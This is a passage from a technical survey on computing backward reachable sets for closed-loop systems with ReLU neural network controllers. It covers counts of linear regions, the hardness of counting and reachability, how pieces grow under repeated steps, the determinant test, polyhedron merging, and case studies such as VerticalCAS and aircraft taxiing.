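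*Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) gives an exact closed-loop computation for VerticalCAS, without rounding. The networks have five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The intruder stays at constant altitude, so the motion is affine for each acceleration. The analysis covers up to three possible accelerations per advisory, while an earlier tool could use only one, either the middle or the worst.

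The computation covers relative altitudes from −400 to −100, climb rates from −100 to 100, and times from 25 down to 15 seconds. Within these limits, starting from "clear of conflict", only four of the nine advisories can occur, so the analysis can leave out five networks. A program built one hybrid zonotope containing every pair of a state and a possible next state. This took 2.8 seconds and required 842 binary variables. Computing the reachable sets and finding a violation of the safety requirement took another 0.8 seconds.

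The paper runs this computation forwards from a set of initial states. One can also use the same set of pairs to compute backwards, by keeping only the pairs whose next state is in the unsafe set and taking the states that precede it.

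## How many pieces can one network produce?

A network with N hidden neurons has 2ᴺ conceivable activation patterns, but only some give regions, and only some regions contribute a piece to the backward set. In the marching example, eight of the 16 patterns give regions, and with the target 0.5 ≤ p ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 1, only three of those regions (1111, 0111 and 0011) contribute a piece. The 21-neuron VerticalCAS networks had about 2.1 million conceivable patterns, at most 1,562 regions and an average of 131 pieces.

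If the target is a single polyhedron, the number of pieces cannot exceed the number of regions. Marching usually has to visit every region to find the pieces, so the number of regions largely determines how much computation it needs.

### One hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches on a hyperplane, which is a line in the plane and an ordinary plane in three dimensions. Let r(N, n) be the largest number of regions that N hyperplanes can create in n dimensions. Suppose N − 1 hyperplanes are in place and we add one more. The new hyperplane is itself a space of n − 1 dimensions, and the old ones cut it into at most r(N − 1, n − 1) parts. Each part splits one existing region in two, so

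r(N, n) = r(N − 1, n) + r(N − 1, n − 1).

With no hyperplanes there is one region, and the solution is

r(N, n) = C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N neurons. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, point out that randomly chosen hyperplanes produce exactly this many regions.

For 16 neurons and two state variables, the formula gives 1 + 16 + 120 = 137 regions, compared with 65,536 conceivable patterns. With five state variables, the same 16 neurons can produce 1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820 + 4,368 = 6,885 regions. The gap widens as the layer grows:

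| Neurons | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 137 | 697 | 6,885 |
| 64 | 2,081 | 43,745 | 8,303,633 |
| 300 | 45,151 | 4,500,251 | 19.9 billion |

When N is much larger than n, the count is close to Nⁿ/n!, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the count by about 4 in two dimensions and 32 in five. Marching took 0.03 seconds per region on the oscillator network. At that speed, 45,151 regions would take 23 minutes and 19.9 billion would take 19 years. If there are no more neurons than state variables, the formula gives 2ᴺ, so every pattern can occur.

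### How depth can multiply regions

The boundary where a later-layer neuron switches on or off bends wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier neuron. Gaines and Bi show that the counting argument still works for a neuron in the last hidden layer, which adds as many regions as its boundary has flat parts. In their example, three first-layer neurons divide the plane into seven regions. The boundary of a second-layer neuron forms a ring of six segments that splits six of these regions, making 13. A fourth straight line could have split at most four regions, making at most 11.

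Carefully chosen weights can make the number of regions grow much faster. Consider a layer of two neurons that computes

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5).

As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. The layer folds the interval in half and stretches it to its original length, so whatever the next layer does over the interval occurs twice as x goes from 0 to 1. Ten such layers, with 20 neurons in total, divide the interval into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions, whereas a single layer of 20 neurons can divide a line into at most 21.

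*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) extends folding to several inputs, and proves that the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) gives explicit formulas for the layers of such a network, which could serve as a hard test case for an enumeration program. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) improves the construction slightly. If each of L hidden layers has w neurons and w is at least 3n, some choice of weights gives at least

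(⌊w/n⌋ + 1)ⁿ⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ · r(w, n)

regions, where ⌊w/n⌋ is w/n rounded down.

Inside any region formed by the earlier layers, the next layer's boundaries are flat, so its w neurons cut that region into at most r(w, n) parts. A network with L such layers therefore has at most r(w, n)ᴸ regions.

Gaines and Bi's networks with four inputs and four hidden layers of 16 neurons show how far apart these numbers are:

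| Quantity | Number |
|---|---|
| Conceivable patterns, 2⁶⁴ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Upper bound on regions, 2,517⁴ | 4.0 × 10¹³ |
| Regions guaranteed by the folding construction | 6.1 × 10¹¹ |
| Most regions for one layer of 64 neurons | 679,121 |
| Average regions found in trained networks | 624,000 |

The trained networks have about a millionth as many regions as folding could produce. Their count is close to that of a single layer with the same total number of neurons.

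### How many regions do typical networks have?

Hanin and Rolnick explain why depth usually adds so few regions. Along a line through the input space, a new region begins only where some neuron's input z crosses zero. A neuron can create many regions only if its z crosses zero many times, which requires either steep slopes or weights and biases that fit together precisely, as in the folding example. Neither is likely with random weights, so each neuron's z crosses zero only a few times per unit of length, and the number of regions along the line is roughly proportional to N. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves this for the average network at initialization.

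In n dimensions, the corresponding theorem by Hanin and Rolnick concerns the average number of regions in a sufficiently large cube. Per unit of volume, it is at most

(TN)ⁿ/n!

when N is at least n. The constant T does not depend on N, and depth does not appear in the formula. The theorem makes four assumptions about the random weights and biases:

- The weights have a joint probability density.
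- Any group of biases still has a density once all weights and other biases are known.
- The gradient of every neuron's z has bounded moments at every input: the average of its length to the power m is at most Cᵐ for some constant C.
- The density of the biases is bounded, by one constant factor per neuron.

The last two assumptions exclude steep slopes and finely tuned biases, and the constants in these assumptions determine T. In wide networks with standard random weights, the gradient bound depends on the ratio of depth to width, so depth can still affect the number of pieces through T.

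The theorem also requires that no two connections share a weight, so it doesn't cover several time steps written as one large network, where every step repeats the same controller's weights.

Training changes the weights, and Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that nothing guarantees the constants stay bounded. In one of their experiments, networks with three layers of 32 neurons had to memorize random labels for points in the plane. The rule N²/2 gives 4,608 regions, which is about where the networks started. The number rose during 2,000 passes through the data, but never by more than a small constant factor. When networks were trained on handwritten digits, the number of regions in two-dimensional slices fell slightly, then recovered.

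Gaines and Bi's counts for trained networks suggest the same. Their networks with five inputs and 64 hidden neurons have 5.03 million regions on average, compared with 8.3 million from the one-layer formula. Vincent and Schwager's rule of thumb, Nⁿ, would give 1.07 billion here, about 200 times too many, because it omits the division by n!.

Later studies mostly find that training rearranges the regions but does not bring their number near the theoretical maximum. Chaudhari and Moura (2025), in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, summarize the earlier evidence as showing far fewer regions than that maximum. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites a study of networks trained by deep reinforcement learning, a setting closer to control. In that study, the density of regions along state-space trajectories fell during training.

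A lower density near the data does not guarantee fewer pieces. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) cites work in which regions moved away from the data and towards the decision boundary late in training. In a collision avoidance network, the decision boundary is the edge of an advisory's preimage, so regions could accumulate where a backward computation must enumerate them. The paper also derives a formula for how often neurons switch along a line segment in a network with Gaussian random weights. The formula accurately predicts the counts at initialization, but the paper's conclusions about trained networks are only empirical. Nⁿ/n! is therefore a reasonable but unproven planning estimate of the number of pieces in an ordinary trained controller.

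### Is it easier to count regions than to list them?

An engineer might want to know the number of regions before starting a long enumeration, but according to Vincent and Schwager, no method has been shown to estimate it accurately without listing them. Results from complexity theory suggest that a general shortcut is unlikely, but they depend on what counts as a region. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* compares six definitions and uses a six-neuron network that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) to show that they can give different numbers. The last column shows the definitions applied to the marching example.

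| Definition | What counts as one region | Six-neuron network | Marching example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation region | all inputs with one pattern, even if they form a flat set | 7 | 8 |
| Proper activation region | the same, but only if the set has an interior | 5 | 8 |
| Convex region | one polyhedron in the smallest subdivision on which the function is affine | 4 | 5 |
| Open connected region | a largest open, connected set on which the function is affine | 3 | 5 |
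| Closed connected region | a largest closed, connected set with an interior on which the function is affine | 3 | 5 |
| Affine region | a largest set with an interior on which the function is affine, connected or not | 3 | 5 |

Marching lists proper activation regions. The last four definitions depend only on the function the network computes, so they merge the four regions where u = 0 in the marching example.

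For networks with one hidden layer, counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Checking whether there is more than one region takes only polynomial time.

With two or more hidden layers, even that check is NP-hard under the last four definitions. NP-hard problems have no known algorithm that runs in polynomial time on every instance. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose output is zero everywhere if the formula has no solution, and positive near each solution otherwise. With three or more hidden layers, approximating the number of regions to within a factor smaller than 2ⁿ + 1 is also NP-hard. These results do not cover the first two definitions, under which there is more than one region whenever any first-layer neuron depends on the input. The paper therefore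 proves that it is hard to count the regions that marching lists exactly, but leaves open whether it is also hard to estimate their number well.

The hardness result for one hidden layer is consistent with the binomial formula, which is quick to evaluate but exact only for hyperplanes in general position. This means, among other things, that no two are parallel and no more than n meet at a point. The hard cases violate this condition. In one family, every neuron computes the difference between two inputs, so all the hyperplanes pass through the origin. Weights drawn from a probability density almost surely put the hyperplanes in general position, and the formula then gives the number of regions in the whole space.

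### Deciding whether any input reaches the target

A safety check only has to determine whether at least one piece exists inside the allowed inputs, not count the regions. Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that this problem is NP-complete for a single network. It is NP-hard, but a "yes" answer has a short proof, an activation pattern, that a single linear program can check quickly.

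Katz and colleagues had published the result earlier, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of the proof. The proof that the problem is in NP relied on guessing an input, without showing that the input can be written with polynomially many digits. The hardness proof relied on inputs that behave like 0 or 1, but the part of the network meant to enforce this also allowed values in between.

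The repaired construction uses

ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5),

which equals |x − 0.5|. For x between 0 and 1, it reaches its maximum of 0.5 only at the two ends. To encode a logical formula with k variables, the network adds up this expression for k inputs and subtracts a penalty for every clause that is not satisfied. The output reaches k/2 exactly when the inputs are a solution of the formula. One hidden layer and one output are enough, so restricting the network to a simple structure does not remove the difficulty.

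The same problem is hard for a closed loop. If A = 0 and B copies the network's output into one state coordinate, deciding whether any state enters the target in one step is the same as deciding whether the network can produce a certain output.

The construction needs one input for every variable in the formula. A controller with two state variables could encode only a two-variable formula, which has just four possible assignments to check. The proof shows that no algorithm is fast on every network as the networks grow, unless all problems in NP have fast algorithms. It gives no estimate of the time needed for a particular controller with 16 neurons. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, because the number of patterns to test is then limited too.

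Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) analyze how the difficulty depends on the number of inputs and layers in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. A network with n inputs and L hidden layers of at most w neurons each has at most on the order of wᴸⁿ regions, so testing them all takes polynomial time when L and n are fixed. Froese and colleagues show that the exponent in the running time must in general grow with n, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that solving logical formulas takes exponential time in the worst case. Under this assumption, no algorithm can do fundamentally better than enumeration on every network, even to decide whether the output is ever positive.

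Froese and colleagues prove that the positivity question is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers can grow. This fits the folding example, in which each additional layer of two neurons doubles the number of intervals. A controller with two or three state variables and a few hidden layers avoids the difficulties caused by many inputs and many layers.

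## How does the number of pieces grow over several time steps?

A safety check that covers several seconds of motion can need dozens of backward steps. Each step cuts up the set from the previous step, so in the worst case the number of pieces multiplies every time. In practice, the growth rate depends mostly on whether the closed loop sends states from different parts of the state space to the same place, and less on the number of neurons.

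### One long network or many short steps

Applying a network with N hidden neurons t times is the same as applying one longer network made of t copies of its layers, a construction researchers call unrolling. Vincent and Schwager point out that the longer network has tN hidden neurons. Joining the copies adds no neurons, because the affine output layer of one copy and the first affine step of the next combine into a single affine map.

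The unrolled network can also include a linear plant, which is affine and so merges into the next copy in the same way. Only the state needs extra neurons, which carry it past the controller's hidden layers. *BernBRS* (2026) merges the closed loop in this way for controllers that use polynomial activation functions instead of ReLUs. One extra layer per step enforces the limits on the control input. The plant matrices may change from step to step, as they do when an engineer linearizes a nonlinear plant along a planned trajectory. The merged network equals the closed loop everywhere in the chosen box of inputs, so anything proved about the network there also holds for the loop.

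The backward set over t steps can be computed by unrolling the network, or by inverting one step at a time and using each backward set as the target for the next. Both methods give the same pieces. An activation pattern of the unrolled network is a list of t one-step patterns, so each region of the unrolled network contains the states that pass through one sequence of one-step regions. Repeated inversion builds the same sequences, starting from the last step.

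Marching through the unrolled network and repeated inversion require different amounts of computation. Marching visits every sequence of regions that occurs, including those that never lead to the target, and each region has tN inequalities. Repeated inversion lists the one-step regions once, with N inequalities each, and then combines them with the pieces found so far. With 248 regions and a backward set of 1,000 pieces, the next step would require up to 248,000 feasibility checks, although comparing bounding boxes can settle many of them without a linear program. Repeated inversion also produces every set from P₁ to Pₜ, which a safety check needs, and allows a program to simplify each set before continuing.

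The one-step recursion fails if the loop has a memory that the state does not include. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) study plants and controllers that are recurrent ReLU networks, whose layers also receive their own outputs from the previous time step. The next state depends on both this memory and the present state, so Pₜ is not the preimage of Pₜ₋₁. Zhang and Xu instead construct the set of all pairs of an initial state and the state it leads to at the chosen time, and keep the pairs that end in the target. The result is exact. Describing the set still takes a binary variable at every time step for each neuron that can be either on or off, although they present the method as a way to avoid unrolling. To limit this growth, a user can replace some of these neurons with convex bounds, but the result is then no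 longer exact.

### The worst case

If one step has R regions and the target consists of m polyhedra, the next set has at most Rm pieces, because each region contributes at most one piece per polyhedron. If the original target is a single polyhedron, the set after t steps, Pₜ, therefore has at most Rᵗ pieces. With ten regions, there could be up to ten billion pieces after ten steps.

Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Local large deviations for linear-region growth in random piecewise-linear networks*, work with a general form of this bound. Suppose a piecewise affine map sends a polytope into itself, and let Mₜ be the smallest number of convex polytopes that cover it such that the t-step map is affine on each. Then

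Mₛ₊ₜ ≤ Mₛ · Mₜ.

For a loop that repeats the same map, this implies that the average growth factor per step, the t-th root of Mₜ, approaches a limit and never falls below it. The count after any fixed number of steps therefore gives an upper bound on long-run growth. For example, if a loop has 1,000 pieces after ten steps, the number of pieces can grow by a factor of at most about 2 per step on average from then on, even if a single step has 50. Özkan and Hirsch stress that no matching lower bound holds, so the true count can stay far below the product.

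Most multi-step methods avoid listing pieces by approximating the set. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) states that no scalable algorithm exists for computing backward sets directly. It considers nonlinear plants, whose backward sets generally can't be described by a finite list of polyhedra. The paper's method computes a box that contains the backward set, then searches for the largest part of the box from which the system provably enters the target.

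### A loop that folds the line

Two controllers for the same plant show how much the growth can vary. The state is a single number, and the plant is

x⁺ = 2x + u,

so the state doubles at every step if the controller does nothing.

Let the controller be u = −4ReLU(x − 0.5), with one neuron. The closed loop is x⁺ = 2x for x ≤ 0.5 and x⁺ = 2 − 2x for x ≥ 0.5. It stretches the interval [0, 1] to twice its length and folds it back onto itself. For the target [0.6, 0.8], the backward sets are:

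| Steps | Backward set | Intervals | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.6, 0.8] | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | [0.3, 0.4] ∪ [0.6, 0.7] | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | [0.15, 0.2] ∪ [0.3, 0.35] ∪ [0.65, 0.7] ∪ [0.8, 0.85] | 4 | 0.2 |
| t | 2ᵗ intervals of length 0.2/2ᵗ | 2ᵗ | 0.2 |

Each interval has two preimages, one in each half of [0, 1], and each preimage is half as long as the interval. The number of intervals therefore doubles at every step, while their total length stays the same. After ten steps there are 1,024 intervals, each about 0.0002 long, and after 20 steps there are more than a million.

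This reaches the worst case Rᵗ exactly. The intervals could only touch at x = 0.5, but from there the system moves to 1 and then to 0, where it stays, so 0.5 is not in any of the sets. The backward set therefore consists of 2ᵗ separate parts, and no shorter list of intervals can describe it.

On [0, 1], this is the same map as the two-neuron folding layer described earlier, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also uses to explain the power of depth. The closed loop reuses the same neuron at every time step, so it needs no extra parameters, whereas a deep network needs another copy of the layer each time the number of pieces doubles.

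The growth is unavoidable for any loop that stretches every part of an interval but keeps the state inside it. Here the t-step map has slope 2ᵗ or −2ᵗ everywhere on [0, 1], and its values stay between 0 and 1. Each affine piece is therefore at most 1/2ᵗ long, so covering the interval takes at least 2ᵗ pieces.

### A loop that does not fold

Now give the same plant a controller with two neurons:

u = −1.5ReLU(x) + 1.2ReLU(−x).

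The closed loop is x⁺ = 0.5x for x ≥ 0 and x⁺ = 0.8x for x ≤ 0. For the target [−0.1, 0.1], the one-step backward set is [−0.125, 0.2], and the two-step set is [−0.15625, 0.4]. After t steps it is

Pₜ = [−0.1/0.8ᵗ, 0.1·2ᵗ].

In this example, the backward reachable set is always a single interval. The boundary between the two regions cuts it at 0, so it has two pieces at every step. The worst-case bound is still 2ᵗ, the same as for the folding loop.

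A program that keeps every non-empty piece would not get this answer. Neighbouring regions both include their boundary, so the state 0 satisfies the inequalities of every sequence of regions. After t steps, the program would have two intervals and 2ᵗ − 2 copies of the point {0}. The copies add no states, but there would be about a million of them after 20 steps. The program can avoid this if, after every step, it removes the pieces that lie inside other pieces.

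Unrolling the system over several time steps uses one copy of the network per step, which can make many boundaries meet at one point. If the controller switches between linear pieces at the equilibrium, a boundary from every copy passes through that point. Yarbrough and colleagues report that Vincent and Schwager's program returns incorrect results for networks in which many boundaries meet at the origin. The marching theorem doesn't exclude such networks, so the cause is probably numerical.

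### Why folding matters more than the number of neurons

The growth depends on how many regions contain states that move into a given small piece of the current backward set, because each such region contributes one piece to the next set. In the folding loop, each half of [0, 1] maps onto almost all of [0, 1], so every piece has two predecessors. In the loop without folding, positive states stay positive and negative states stay negative, so a piece has only one predecessor unless it extends across 0.

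For one-dimensional loops, a theorem links folding to exponential growth. *Expressivity of Neural Networks via Chaotic Itineraries beyond Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2021) cites this theorem, which Misiurewicz and Szlenk published in 1980. If a continuous map of an interval into itself switches between rising and falling a finite number of times, then repeating the map makes the number of rising and falling stretches grow at a rate equal to the map's topological entropy, a standard measure of how complicated its dynamics are. According to *Depth-Width Trade-offs for Neural Networks via Topological Entropy* (2020), the entropy of k steps is k times that of one step.

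The number of affine pieces grows at the same exponential rate as the number of rising and falling stretches. The t-step map can have a breakpoint only at a state that reaches a breakpoint of the one-step map in fewer than t steps. Each rising or falling stretch can contain only one such state for each breakpoint and number of steps. If the one-step map always rises or always falls and has R pieces, the t-step map therefore has at most t(R − 1) + 1 pieces, regardless of the number of neurons.

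Imperfect folding can also cause exponential growth. Suppose the controller's gain in the folding example drops from 4 to 3.5, so that the closed loop is x⁺ = 1.75 − 1.5x for x ≥ 0.5. The first four steps now give 2, 4, 8 and 14 intervals. The fourth number is 14 instead of 16 because one of the eight intervals, about [1.03, 1.07], lies above 1, the highest value the loop can produce, and so has no preimage. The growth is slower but still exponential, because the loop maps [0, 1] into itself and stretches every part of it by a factor of at least 1.5.

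Özkan and Hirsch study this loss for sequences of folding maps with small random errors. In their forward description, a piece splits at the next step only if its image contains the point where the next map folds, and an image too close to one end of the interval may miss that point. They prove that the number of pieces grows by a factor as close to 2 per step as desired if the errors are small enough. Exponential growth therefore doesn't require finely tuned weights, but the controller must be close to a folding one. Networks with ordinary random weights are usually far from that.

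In higher dimensions, a loop can fold along every coordinate at once. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) describes a network that cuts an n-dimensional cube into small cubes and maps each of them onto the whole cube by scaling and mirroring. Two independent copies of the folding loop do this in the plane. Together they have two neurons and four regions, and the t-step backward set of the target [0.6, 0.8] × [0.6, 0.8] consists of 4ᵗ separate squares.

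Compare this with the double integrator and the one-neuron controller u = −ReLU(p + v) from earlier, with the square |p| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 1 as the target. Its backward sets have two pieces after one step and four after two. The worst case for three steps is eight, but there are only six. The plant and controller have no constant terms, so every boundary consists of rays from the origin. The line p + v = 0 contributes two rays, and each further step adds one preimage of each. The directions of the new rays in the first three steps are

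(1, −1) and (−1, 1); (1, 1) and (−2, 1); (−1, 3) and (−3, 1).

After t steps, 2t rays divide the plane into 2t sectors. The target contains the origin in its interior, so every sector contributes a piece.

| Closed loop | Neurons | Pieces, 1 step | 2 steps | 10 steps | Worst case, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding loop | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Loop without folding | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1,024 |
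| Double integrator | 1 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 1,024 |
| Two copies of the folding loop | 2 | 4 | 16 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

The table leaves out flat pieces that other pieces already contain.

### A determinant test

A program can often prove that no two states have the same successor by checking the signs of some determinants. Vincent and Schwager take this test from the older literature on piecewise affine functions. The closed-loop matrix on region k is Cₖ, which equals A + BKₖ for a linear plant. For each r from 1 to n, the program computes the determinant of the top-left r × r block of every Cₖ. If, for each r, this determinant is nonzero and has the same sign in all regions, the closed loop is a homeomorphism, so each state has exactly one predecessor.

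In one dimension, the test only compares slopes. The folding loop has slopes 2 and −2 and fails, while the other loop has slopes 0.5 and 0.8 and passes. For the double integrator, the top-left entries are 1 and 0.5, as are the full determinants, so it also passes.

A piecewise linear map can have a positive full determinant on every piece and still not be one-to-one. For example, a map that doubles every state's angle around the origin sends two different states to each point other than the origin.

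A composition of homeomorphisms is also a homeomorphism, so testing the one-step regions once is enough for any number of steps. If the target is connected, marching can then restrict its search to a connected backward set, as described earlier.

The search starts from one state in the backward set. If the target contains an equilibrium, the search can start there. Otherwise, one can pick a point y inside the target and solve (A + BKₖ)x + Bgₖ = y for each region k until a solution lies in its own region. Such a solution always exists if the closed-loop map is a homeomorphism. Repeating this t times, with each solution replacing y in the next round, gives a state from which the system reaches the original y in t steps.

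Vincent and Schwager were surprised that so many of their trained networks passed the test, because they had not trained them to pass it. One likely reason is that the networks model physical systems over short time steps. The state then changes little from one step to the next, so each Cₖ is close to the identity matrix and all the determinants are close to 1. The same holds for a linear plant with a short time step, unless the controller reacts very strongly. But a shorter time step requires more steps to cover the same period.

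The test can miss a homeomorphism. Consider the plant and controller

x₁⁺ = x₂ + u, x₂⁺ = 0.5x₁, u = 1 − 1.7ReLU(x₁) − 1.7ReLU(−x₁).

The top-left entry of the closed-loop matrix is −1.7 for positive x₁ and 1.7 for negative x₁, so the test fails. Yet every state has exactly one predecessor, given by x₁ = 2x₂⁺ and x₂ = x₁⁺ − 1 + 1.7|x₁|. Swapping the order of the two next-state coordinates makes the test succeed.

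This loop, known as the Lozi map, also shows that a homeomorphism in two dimensions can have exponentially many pieces. It maps the triangle with corners near (1.34, 0), (−1.28, 0.67) and (−0.51, −0.64) into itself. This triangle contains the horizontal segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Each step makes every straight part of the segment at least 1.3 times as wide, so after t steps the widths of the parts add up to at least 1.3ᵗ. No straight part can be wider than the triangle, which measures about 2.63 across, so the segment crosses at least 1.3ᵗ/2.63 regions of the t-step network. For 50 steps, that is more than 180,000 regions.

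If the triangle is the target, its t-step backward set contains the triangle, so the set has at least this many pieces even though it is connected. In two or more dimensions, stretching and bending can therefore make the number of pieces grow exponentially, even when no two states are sent to the same place. Passing the determinant test restricts the search to one connected set, but that set can still have many pieces.

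### Ten steps of a learned oscillator

Vincent and Schwager's test of the restricted search on the van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two state variables, also gives some idea of how pieces multiply in a trained network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons to predict the oscillator's state a tenth of a second later. The network has 248 regions for one step and 33,946 for ten steps.

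The tenfold unrolled network therefore has about 137 times as many regions. Under the planning estimate for a single network, Nⁿ/n!, multiplying the number of neurons by t multiplies the number of regions by tⁿ, which is 10² = 100 here. The worst case is 248¹⁰ regions, or about 9 × 10²³. Vincent and Schwager report the two counts but do not compare them with these formulas. The comparison here is only simple arithmetic on their figures.

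The two counts are also weak evidence for a general law, since the theorem behind the estimate does not cover unrolled loops. The folding loop has 1,024 regions after ten steps, but scaling its two regions after one step by tⁿ predicts about 20. Two counts are too few to distinguish quadratic growth from slow exponential growth, since multiplying by about 1.73 at each step would also turn 248 into 33,946 in nine more steps.

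Vincent and Schwager continued to 30 steps, with an unrolled network of 1,200 neurons. That network would have about two billion regions if the number grew by a factor of 1.73 per step, but about 300,000 if it grew quadratically. They finished the computation on an old laptop, which makes roughly quadratic growth more plausible. However, they do not report the number of regions for 30 steps, and their search did not have to visit all of them.

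The ten-step search skipped 92% of the regions and finished in one minute instead of 16. It could do this because the network passes the determinant test and the target was a small polyhedron around a stable equilibrium, from which the search could start. The saving depends on how much of the state space the backward set covers, since a set that fills most of the domain would leave few regions to skip.

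### Merging pieces

Many boundaries between pieces are irrelevant to the backward set because they only mark where a neuron switches at some time step, and the states on both sides reach the target. If two neighbouring pieces together form a convex polyhedron, a program can replace them with that polyhedron without changing the set. This discards the record of which affine function applies where, but simulating the system from any given state recovers the function that applies there.

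The two-step backward set of the double integrator shows how this works. In two of its four pieces, the neuron is on at the present step. They are the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, −1) and (1, 1), and the quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 3) and (−2, 2). To check whether their union is convex, take the inequalities that define either piece and keep those that hold on both. This leaves

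0 ≤ p + v ≤ 2, p ≤ 1, v − p ≤ 4.

These inequalities define a polyhedron called the envelope. The union of two polyhedra is convex exactly when it equals their envelope. The two are equal here because the only constraints dropped were v ≤ p and v ≥ p, which describe the two sides of the shared edge. Merging the two pieces reduces the total from four to three, and no other pair of neighbours has a convex union. The third step then produces five pieces instead of six.

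Merging leaves a single interval after every step in the loop without folding, but it does not reduce the number of intervals in the folding loop, because they never touch.

*Exact Join Detection for Convex Polyhedra and Other Numerical Abstractions* (Bagnara, Hill and Zaffanella, 2009) gives an algorithm that decides whether the union of two convex polyhedra is convex, with a better worst-case running time than earlier ones. Software can apply such a test repeatedly, as in the merge function of mpt4py, a Python toolbox for polyhedra, which cycles through a list of polyhedra and joins neighbours whose union is convex. The final number of polyhedra can depend on the order in which a program tries the pairs, and it need not be the smallest possible. Merging pairs can also stop too early when three or more polyhedra have a convex union but no two of them do.

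Finding the smallest number of pieces is much harder. In *Optimal Complexity Reduction of Piecewise Affine Models based on Hyperplane Arrangements*, Geyer, Torrisi and Morari (2004) extend every facet of every polyhedron to a hyperplane. The hyperplanes cut the space into cells, and each cell has a list of plus and minus signs that records which side of each hyperplane it is on. The union of two cells is convex exactly when their lists differ in one sign, so their algorithm can test for convexity by comparing lists, without solving more linear programs.

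The algorithm then starts from the envelope of the cells that belong to the set. If the envelope also contains cells outside the set, the algorithm cuts it along one of the hyperplanes and repeats the process on each part. It tries the hyperplanes in turn and abandons a choice once that choice cannot lead to fewer polyhedra than the best solution so far. The result has the smallest number of non-overlapping polyhedra that can be built from the original ones. Allowing new cuts could in principle reduce the number further, but Geyer and colleagues had not seen this happen in applications.

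One example is a controller with two state variables, described by 252 polyhedra. Extending the facets gives 135 lines and 5,200 cells, which the algorithm reduces to 39 polyhedra. The whole computation took four and a half minutes on a desktop computer of the time. Merging is more restricted in this example than in a backward set, because only polyhedra with the same control law may merge.

Geyer and colleagues recommend this approach only for a limited number of polyhedra in a low-dimensional space, because the number of cells increases greatly at the start. For example, 135 lines in the plane create at most 9,181 cells, while 135 hyperplanes in five dimensions can create 360 million.

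A later article, *Optimal complexity reduction of polyhedral piecewise affine systems* (2008), calls the minimization problem NP-hard. It adds a second algorithm that can reduce the number of polyhedra further by allowing the merged ones to overlap. The article reports reductions of up to a factor of ten in its examples. Overlaps do not make a backward set incorrect, but they can cause duplicate work at the next step. For repeated backward steps, a fast method that removes most of the unnecessary boundaries is probably more useful than a minimal description, since the program must merge again after every step.

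### Fifty-one steps on a runway

Vincent and Schwager's largest computation combines the connected search, one-step inversion and merging. It models an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second and steers using camera images. The state is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line, up to 5 metres, and its heading error, up to 15 degrees. Each time step lasts 0.2 seconds. This is the closed loop whose 93,298 regions took 44 hours to list, and it passes the determinant test.

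The loop has two stable equilibria. Starting from a small polyhedron around each, Vincent and Schwager computed the backward reachable sets over 51 steps, or about ten seconds of motion. Every state in these sets eventually converges to the corresponding equilibrium. The two final sets together consist of 13,805 polyhedra, some of them too small to show in a plot.

Unrolling the network over all 51 steps would have been impractical. If the number of regions grew as t², the 51-step network would have about 243 million. Listing them would take 13 years at 1.7 seconds per region, the time needed for the one-step network. It would take even longer in practice, because each region would have 51 times as many inequalities. The worst-case bound on the number of regions is 93,298⁵¹, which has 254 digits.

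The final number of polyhedra is smaller than the number of regions for a single step, partly because the sets do not fill the domain and many regions therefore contribute nothing. Vincent and Schwager don't report the number of pieces before merging or how long the 51 steps took, so it is unclear how much each of the three techniques contributed.

Listing the one-step regions would probably be much faster now. Yarbrough and colleagues tested their parallel program on a different network from the same taxiing problem, with two inputs and more than 1,000 neurons. It listed 280,217 regions in 77.6 seconds on a 64-core processor, while Vincent and Schwager's program reached the one-hour limit without finishing. It also listed 6.37 million regions in under 16 minutes for a network with eight inputs and 512 neurons. However, every step after the first still has to combine the one-step regions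 with all the pieces found so far.

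## Can the backward steps be repeated until they cover all time?

The 51 backward steps for the taxiing aircraft cover about ten seconds of motion. An engineer may also want to know which states eventually enter the target, or which converge to an equilibrium, a state that the closed loop maps to itself. The states that converge to an equilibrium form its region of attraction. If the controller has not been chosen yet, the engineer may instead want to know from which states some choice of inputs can keep the system within given limits forever. A control invariant set is a set in which suitable inputs can always keep the state.

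Each question leads to a recursion built from the same one-step inversion as before. The new difficulty is knowing when to stop.

### When a step adds nothing new

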